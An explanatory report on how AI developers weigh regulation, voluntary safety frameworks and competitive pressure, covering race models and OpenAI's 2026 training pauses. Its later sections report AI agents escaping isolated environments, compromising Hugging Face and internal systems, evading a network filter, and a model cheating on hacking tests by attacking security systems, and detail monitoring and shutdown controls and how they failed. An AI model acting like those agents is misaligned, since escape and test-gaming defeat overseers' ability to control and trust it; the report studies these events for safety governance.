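# How AI developers weigh expected regulation and voluntary caution against competitive speed

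## The choice a developer faces when few rules bind it

Governments have passed few laws on how fast companies may build new artificial intelligence (AI) models or how thoroughly they must test them before release, so companies largely decide for themselves. A company's pace depends heavily on its own view of the danger, its guess about future rules and the behaviour of its competitors. The most closely watched companies are the frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable yet built. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. Many smaller firms build products on these models and face a smaller version of the same decision.

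AI companies first published voluntary policies on severe AI risks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. By the autumn of 2026, some of the largest developers had slowed parts of their own work, and their leaders were asking governments and rivals for common restraint. According to the Axios article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, they believed that a company might fall behind if it slowed down but might build something it could not control if it didn't.

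### Harm, expected rules and lost ground

Suppose a company's new model is nearly ready. Its staff have checked whether the model helps amateurs make biological weapons, but they need five more weeks to test how well it can break into computer networks. A rival plans to release a comparable model in two weeks. Congress is debating a bill that would require the unfinished tests, and nobody knows whether it will pass. The company can release the model now, wait, or give it to a small group of customers while it finishes testing.

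One risk of releasing the model is that it could carry out attacks its users could not manage alone, and most of the victims would have no connection to the company. Five weeks of testing would give the developer information about how likely such attacks are, and perhaps time to fix the problems it finds. How much harm the delay prevents also depends on the rival, since attackers may use the rival's model instead.

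The company must also guess what rules are coming. If it skips the tests and the bill passes, it may have to run them on a product that customers already rely on, and then pay the retrofit cost of changing that finished product to comply. But laws take time to take effect. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three federal bills on frontier models that were before Congress in early December. The one they judged strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. A bill on that timetable would hardly affect this month's release. It matters more for slower investments, such as hiring a testing team and keeping the records that a regulator would later want to see.

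A company that slows down may also lose customers to a rival, researchers who prefer to work for the leader, and revenue that would have paid for the next model. These losses arrive within weeks and fall on the company itself, and its finance department can roughly estimate them. It can't do the same for a small chance of a catastrophe or a bill still in committee, so the competitive losses carry more weight in any meeting where people argue from numbers. Governments reason about rival countries in a similar way. Axios quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that America cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

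If a law binds the rival too, both must finish their tests, so the company loses much less by waiting. That is one reason a developer might sincerely ask for a rule that it declines to follow alone.

### Where in a model's life a company can slow down

"Slowing down" can mean different things depending on when it happens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. For a large model, research includes two long stretches of training that a company can hold back separately.

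Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns from a very large amount of data, mostly by predicting what comes next, and this uses enormous amounts of computing power. A company can slow down at this stage by starting later or by training a smaller model. It has to base that decision on forecasts, because nobody can test an ability that the model does not have yet.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards success, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. This can teach a model to work for hours on a hard programming problem, and also to get round obstacles that its designers meant to hold. A company can pause such a run partway, examine the model and resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce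 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that it is harder to argue with the same rigour about AI models.

Next, the company's own staff start using the model, often to write code and do research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. The imagined company with five weeks of testing left could likewise finish its planned tests and find that they were not the right ones.

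Release is the last stage and the one the public sees. A company can postpone it, restrict it to selected customers or switch off particular functions. If it lets people download the model, it can't take the copies back.

The effect of a delay depends on which stage of development it applies to. Holding back a release keeps the model from outside misusers, but staff can keep using it to build its successor, so capability inside the company may grow as fast as before. This matters more as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems that then do the same, becomes practical. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capability grows so that safety work can keep up, therefore has to cover training and internal use. Accidents can also happen at these stages. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped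 their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most of the largest developers have written down in advance when they will slow down. They do this in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company tests for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. Each framework centers on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop.

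The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each field of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it helps a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a regulated or novel threat from start to finish without a human. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

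METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks used capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. How much these commitments are worth depends on their wording and on who applies them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders responsible for keeping the company competitive therefore also decide whether its safeguards are sufficient.

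A threshold also depends on good tests to show whether a model has crossed it. The company in the example hasn't finished testing, so it doesn't know whether its model has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. A framework with rules for models above the threshold doesn't cover this case unless it also forbids release before the tests are complete.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on the safety of frontier models. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress want stricter rules, but that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. California,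 New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Illinois also requires a yearly audit, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). These state laws mostly require developers to plan, publish and report. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

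The European Union's AI Act goes further, but only some of its duties are in force, and lawmakers have postponed those for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice under the Act, which commits them to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Beyond the law, companies have made voluntary commitments in their own frameworks and in the White House Accord of September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the Accord's signatories have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December.

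Future law might also remove duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues reviewed in December would instead leave stronger state laws in place. A company preparing for "regulation" in general is therefore preparing for several incompatible sets of rules.

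Some laws still constrain AI developers. People injured by an AI product can sue under ordinary liability law, and evidence that the company released it before finishing its tests could hurt the company's defence. Consumer-protection law covers deceptive claims about a product, including claims about its safety. Export controls restrict which chips and technologies may go abroad and to whom. The US government also has considerable informal influence. Hashim and colleagues described a bill that would require approval before release and remarked that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

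California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the company writes the standard it must meet. Shipping in two weeks may be illegal in California if the imagined company's framework promises complete cyber tests before release, but probably isn't if the framework promises something vaguer.

### Why a company is careful, and why outsiders can't easily tell

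If the company waits the five weeks, it might be because its leaders think it wrong to expose strangers to a serious danger, whatever the law says. Frontier developers often talk this way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A company's structure can partly protect this motive. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety decisions. The group is less sure about enforcement, and writes that the board's safety committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release.

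The same five weeks could be a legal precaution. A company that tests early has evidence to show a court and less to change if a law is passed. California encourages this. Moses notes that under another state law, SB 813, a voluntary audit by a state-credentialed body is relevant to a company's liability in a later lawsuit, though not conclusive.

Caution can also win a developer customers. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of them and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours later. Within days Anthropic's app had climbed to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The gain in customers doesn't show that Anthropic was seeking them, since the refusal immediately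 lost it a government client and nobody could have been sure the public would approve. When a principled choice also turns out to be profitable, the outcome is little evidence of the developer's motive.

OpenAI was short of computing power when it talked of a pause in September 2026, and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A pause in training could free chips for paying customers, so the shortage may have made caution easier. But Siddiqui's account doesn't show that the shortage caused the caution, and the security incidents of the preceding weeks are enough to explain it.

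Company documents rarely show whether law or voluntary caution prompted a practice, because companies reuse the same work for different purposes. OpenAI (2026) partly separated the two in May, when it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the *Preparedness Framework*, and both cover cyber offence. An outsider who learns that OpenAI ran a cyber test therefore cannot tell which document prompted it, and quite possibly both did.

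Even insiders can judge a developer's conduct differently. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the warning about the danger but still believed that the company was "trying its best".

Lobbying is somewhat better evidence than speeches, because it costs money and aims at a particular result. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against what they say in public, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Both accounts can be true. A company may want audits but object to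 a particular bill, or it may support audits only while it can still block them.

How long a developer stays cautious should depend on its motive. Caution adopted for fear of a law should weaken if the bill fails, as should caution meant to win customers if they stop noticing it. Ethical caution ought to outlast both, but leaders who believe a careless rival would do more damage can persuade themselves that racing is the moral choice.

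## How competition pushes developers to cut safety work

A developer that wants to be careful can still cut safety work because a rival is close behind. Researchers study this pressure with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early AI race model that is simple enough to work through by hand.

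### A race with one winner

In one model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and finishing first matters a great deal because the AI will be so powerful. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly, so if the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of disaster.

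A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's advantage is D, and the enmity between them is e. In a Nash equilibrium, neither team can gain by changing only its own safety level. Here the leader chooses a level of D/e, as long as D is smaller than e. The follower must be less careful by D to keep pace, so its level is D/e − D. For example, if the leader's capability is 0.7, the follower's is 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, then D is 0.2 and the safety levels are 0.4 and 0.2. Both teams score 0.3 (capability minus safety level), and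 the leader wins the tie.

The follower can't gain by cutting safety further. The leader's AI has a 40% chance of working, and the follower values that outcome at 0.5, so the follower's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To win, it would have to drop its safety level just below 0.2. It would then have slightly less than a 20% chance of a success worth 1, so its expected payoff would fall just below 0.2. Extra care wouldn't help it either, because it would still lose.

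The leader's expected payoff is 0.4. If it cut more precautions, it would still win, but with a lower chance of success. If it added precautions, the follower would win with a safety level of 0.2, and the leader's payoff would fall to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Halving the lead to 0.1 lowers the safety levels to 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. The follower's expected payoff is 0.1 if it stays behind and slightly less if it wins. The leader's is 0.2, and would drop to 0.05 if it became more careful. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, although neither team fears a disaster any less than before.

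| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0% |

The follower never builds anything in these examples. The leader takes its risks only because the follower would otherwise overtake it.

In the model, extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does knowing rivals' capabilities. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum of 1. Two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, then have a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 67%. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Lowering enmity to 0.5 cuts the two-team figures to zero and 42%.

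Knowing where rivals stand increases the danger here because a team that is level with its rival can win outright by cutting safety slightly. Without that knowledge, the same cut only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. Extra teams generally increase the danger too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and they seldom win against many rivals.

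### Why firms might cooperate

If every team in the race would prefer a safer result, they face a collective action problem, because all would gain if everyone held back but each expects to lose by holding back alone. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked why drug companies don't keep cutting safety to compete with each other. The explanation they found most plausible is that customers, courts and regulators make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause.

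These pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developer may not know. Much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product. A catastrophe could also cost more than the responsible company can pay, which limits how much the threat of a lawsuit deters it.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. In the earlier example, a company has five weeks of cyber tests left and a rival is about to release. The company is more likely to finish the tests if it trusts the rival to do the same, and if both stand to gain a lot from being careful. It is also more likely to finish if it would lose little should the rival release early, and would gain little by releasing early itself. The fifth condition is that both expect to suffer badly if both rush.

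Askell and colleagues want companies to cooperate in a narrow sense, by maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else. They suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight and rewarding firms that meet higher standards. They rely on economic reasoning and comparisons with other industries, so they don't measure how much these steps would help.

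### Developers who copy whoever is doing well

The 2013 model assumes that teams calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the less demanding assumption that developers tend to copy those who earn more. A population of virtual developers race in pairs, each using one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe at first and then copying the opponent's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the developer is to adopt the other's strategy. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

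Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the risk of a setback is 60%, and the final prize is worth 1 and far outweighs any income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize and earn 0.5 each per unit of racing time. Two unsafe developers also share it but finish sooner, which would earn them 0.75 each, but they have only a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so each expects 0.3. Both would therefore do better if both were safe.

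An unsafe developer that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize, with expected earnings of 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the safe developer gets nothing. In a population split equally between the two, unsafe developers average 0.45 and safe ones 0.25. Others copy the unsafe developers until everyone is unsafe and earns an average of 0.3.

For this speed advantage, the conflict exists when the risk of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers come to act safely by copying one another, without regulation. Below 33%, developers earn more when they are all unsafe, and Han and colleagues conclude that requiring safety would hold back useful innovation. Regulation therefore helps only in the middle range, which widens as more developers join because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins.

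The conclusion about over-regulation depends on who bears the harm. The model measures welfare as the developers' average earnings. In a short race, the zones stay the same when a setback also hits the other racers, but the calculation leaves out harm to bystanders. A 30% risk of losing one's own investment may be worth taking, but few people would accept a 30% risk of a biological attack so that the winner could finish its product sooner.

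Safe developers tend to do well when the race is long and everyday income outweighs the final prize. Under some conditions they are more cautious than is good for them, and the paper recommends that a regulator encourage risk-taking.

To tell which case applied, a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a way around this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, two developers can pledge to be safe before a race, and the pledge counts only if both make it. A developer that declines may take risks openly without punishment. If both pledge and one cheats, the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

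With this option, developers that openly take risks dominate when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, the most common developers are those that make pledges, keep them, and punish those that break theirs. At high risk, most developers act safely even without a pledge. These outcomes don't require anyone to estimate the risk.

The result depends on the punishment. Without it, a developer could pledge, then race ahead while its partner goes slowly. Punishment works well when it slows the punisher by 0.3 units of speed and the cheat by 1 unit. When it slows both by 1 unit, false pledgers begin to appear. It's hard to see how one AI company would slow down another's research in practice, and Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead. It's uncertain whether that would deter a large developer, which is one reason for interest in enforceable agreements.

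### Models with no finish line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously and can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety research advances at its own fixed rate, g. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

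A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises the rate of disaster the firms would face if they raced:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
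- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them, both firms would earn more by pacing together. But if the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, it earns more by racing too. Racing from the start earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. The same firms facing the same hazard can therefore end up racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. Above the upper limit, the leader gains from a short slowdown even against a rival that never slows.

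The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also took some of the harm to society into account.

The newer model's finding on secrecy is the reverse of the 2013 model's. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information about rivals only to see when a small cut in safety work would win. In the newer model, each firm can respond to a rival's sprint with its own, and that prospect deters sprinting. Actual developers revise their plans all the time, so the newer model fits them better on this point. This finding also gives them a reason to accept embedded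 evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the access of an employee and could report on unreleased models.

Gan (2026) tried to estimate the size of this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three laboratories during a "takeoff" period. The period starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. In the model, racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, the period would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

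These outcomes differ because the laboratories compete for a commercial prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. Removing it second closes less, and the average over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

The racing figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the laboratories in the model would choose to race at that speed. The model assumes a race, so it can estimate how much a common rule would slow racing laboratories but can't show that real laboratories are racing. The estimate also changes considerably with the starting numbers.

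The model suggests why safety requirements alone might not slow anyone down. Requiring every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because each would still gain by going faster. Gan expects the same of the White House Accord, which introduces safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, adding laboratories also makes each one race harder. According to Gan's summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) similarly found that an industry puts more of its resources into speed when it splits into more firms.

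### What people do in a race game

All these models make assumptions about how developers behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave, analysing the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each participant ran an imaginary technology company and competed against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and always earned more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

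Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but this didn't happen. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

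The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates suggest that the player was slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again if behind.

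Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people act less safely. Players also risked only their own earnings, which amounted to a few pounds. Still, people matched their opponent's behavior much more than they responded to the size of the risk, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's view that expectations about a rival can decide the outcome. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same game with frontier language models and found that they adopted more extreme policies than people do, so simulated players may be a poor guide to how people behave.

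### Whether the assumptions fit the market of 2026

The race in the 2013 model ends when one team wins, but in 2026 the leading developers overtake one another within weeks, and several earn money at once. Askell and colleagues had allowed for such a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final prize. They also doubted that being first is always worth much, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules.

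A company has less reason to skip five weeks of tests if the lead it gains will last only three weeks. But rivals that keep overtaking one another are also closely matched, and closely matched rivals cut the most safety work in the 2013 model. If the race never ends, they face the same temptation with every release.

The single prize may still matter if developers believe that recursive self-improvement will soon put one company permanently ahead. They would then have reason to act as though there will be one winner, even while the market has several. The 2013 model is closer to that fear, although Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits present business conditions.

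When the race has several winners with comparable AI systems, any of them could cause a disaster, whereas in the 2013 model only the single winner's safety level matters. Gan's model accounts for this by having a catastrophe at one laboratory destroy what all of them hoped to win.

Safety does not always conflict with competitive speed. Business customers pay for reliability, and a programming agent that deletes their files will lose them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models safety as an ordinary business investment. An AI provider decides how much to spend on safety and negotiates access fees with the firms that build on its system. Those firms then choose their own safety spending and compete for sales. The more they sell, the more they use the AI, which can add to their safety-related costs. This model describes a small product maker's position better than a race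 for supremacy does.

Competition can push a company to cut safety work even when that work speeds up development, if, as Askell and colleagues point out, the same money would speed it up more when spent on something else. That is likely for work whose benefits customers can't see. Someone who buys a programming assistant gains nothing from tests of whether it could help make a biological weapon. Competition should therefore lead companies to maintain work on reliability but cut work on rare, severe harms to outsiders. The race models combine both kinds of work in a single safety level or budget, so they probably exaggerate the pressure to cut reliability work.

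The least realistic assumption in these models is that developers have equal access to computing power. Han and colleagues assume that all unsafe developers move at the same speed, and Gan assumes that laboratories are identical. Actual companies' access differs widely, and some run short, as OpenAI did in September. The 2013 model can represent these differences as gaps in capability. A developer with far more chips than its rivals has a larger lead, so it can do more safety work than either of two well-supplied rivals that are nearly equal in capability.

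Computing power also affects how much time a developer loses by slowing down. Gan assumes that each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months regardless of how fast its research moves, so a slower laboratory has more of it by the later stages. Halving the share used for capability research, from 50% to 25%, therefore lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

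## How a company slows down and what it gives up

AI developers slow down by stopping some computing jobs while others continue, so what they give up depends on which jobs stop and what the machines do instead. The race models simplify this to a company choosing a lower number for its speed. OpenAI published dates and several measurements for its slowdown in 2026, which makes it the easiest case to follow in detail. Anthropic held back at different stages of development.

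### OpenAI's summer slowdown

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provided containers for training, which are closed-off spaces where programs can run. The company later restored the service with many more restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how AI agents are changing its research.

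OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Models are more dangerous at this stage than in pre-training because they practise by running code and using software tools, and can reach other systems if the barriers around them fail. Engineers used the two weeks to strengthen those barriers, attack them to find weaknesses and extend monitoring to more of the company's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the pause on August 18, mentioned no halt to pre-training. By then, some other research had resumed after meeting the new controls, and some remained on hold.

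Meanwhile, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that a different model, the upcoming Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

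Although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused all internal work with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the summer's measures as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It first did smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked, then restarted the large run on August 28. Even if the hold began as early as July 20, it lasted less than six weeks. The run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it did not directly delay the version that OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said on September 1 that some smaller experimental runs remained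 on hold.

OpenAI announced the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. By then it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend later to people defending computer systems. For ordinary customers, the model might stop in the middle of legitimate work. If a monitor detected signs that Astra was exceeding its instructions, it could pause the task for the user to review. Tasks sent through another company's software would stop instead of pausing for review.

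OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra behaved better than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in a set designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave each model very hard hacking exercises and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests without the cyber safeguards that protect the released product. The results can't show how much of the improvement came from the delay, since OpenAI had long been working on several of the training methods.

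### The September pause and the controls that followed

On September 20, an agent training on a task that involved searching for information found a gap in the network filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

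OpenAI responded by suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the fix. This pause was broader but slightly shorter than the summer pause of reinforcement learning. It was also the second in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead, so it lost some of the old run's progress as well as the days of the pause.

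The November account of OpenAI's controls dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The company announced on October 23 that it had resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that internal use of the models had also resumed. Either the restart was gradual or the public learned of it about three weeks after it happened.

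*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, details the controls that OpenAI set out on November 18. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, so engineers can find weaknesses before a model in training does. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff can use the model for ordinary work, and again before release.

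A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the models stop. But the 35 seconds start only once the order is given, and in September it took 18 minutes for a person to acknowledge the alert. A faster stop is most useful when detection triggers it automatically. OpenAI's monitors are supposed to do this whenever a model reaches the internet, but that step failed in September.

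The offline rule ends when staff start using a model for their ordinary work. The model can then access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. The controls allow this use to continue, including in research on later models. But unlike the pauses, they will place some burden on every new model.

### What the restrictions cost in computing power

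Monitoring is the clearest example of a lasting burden. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity every time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger systems, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did. If a likely breach of an important security boundary turns up, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

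OpenAI estimated in August that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of it because the model attempts so many tasks. If a training run uses 1,000 chips for inference, monitoring it takes about 200 more. A company with no spare chips would have to split the original 1,000 between the two, leaving about 833 for the model, or 17% fewer.

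The 20% is an average, and OpenAI warned that the cost varies a great deal between workloads. It applies to only some of what the company runs. In August the rule covered training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company would then make less profit or do less research.

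凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reported that Astra's allocation of computing power had fallen by 59.2%. The figure comes from OpenAI's account of research acceleration, published on September 6, and covers the week after August 7, when the restrictions on Astra took effect. In the same week, the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of what Astra had lost.

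Those percentages suggest that total computing use fell by just over 2%. Suppose Astra had been using 100 units of computing power. It lost 59, and other models gained about 50. Since those 50 were a 17.2% increase, the other models must have been using about 293 units before, so the total fell from about 393 units to 384. Astra's share dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth, and most of the chips it gave up went to other experiments.

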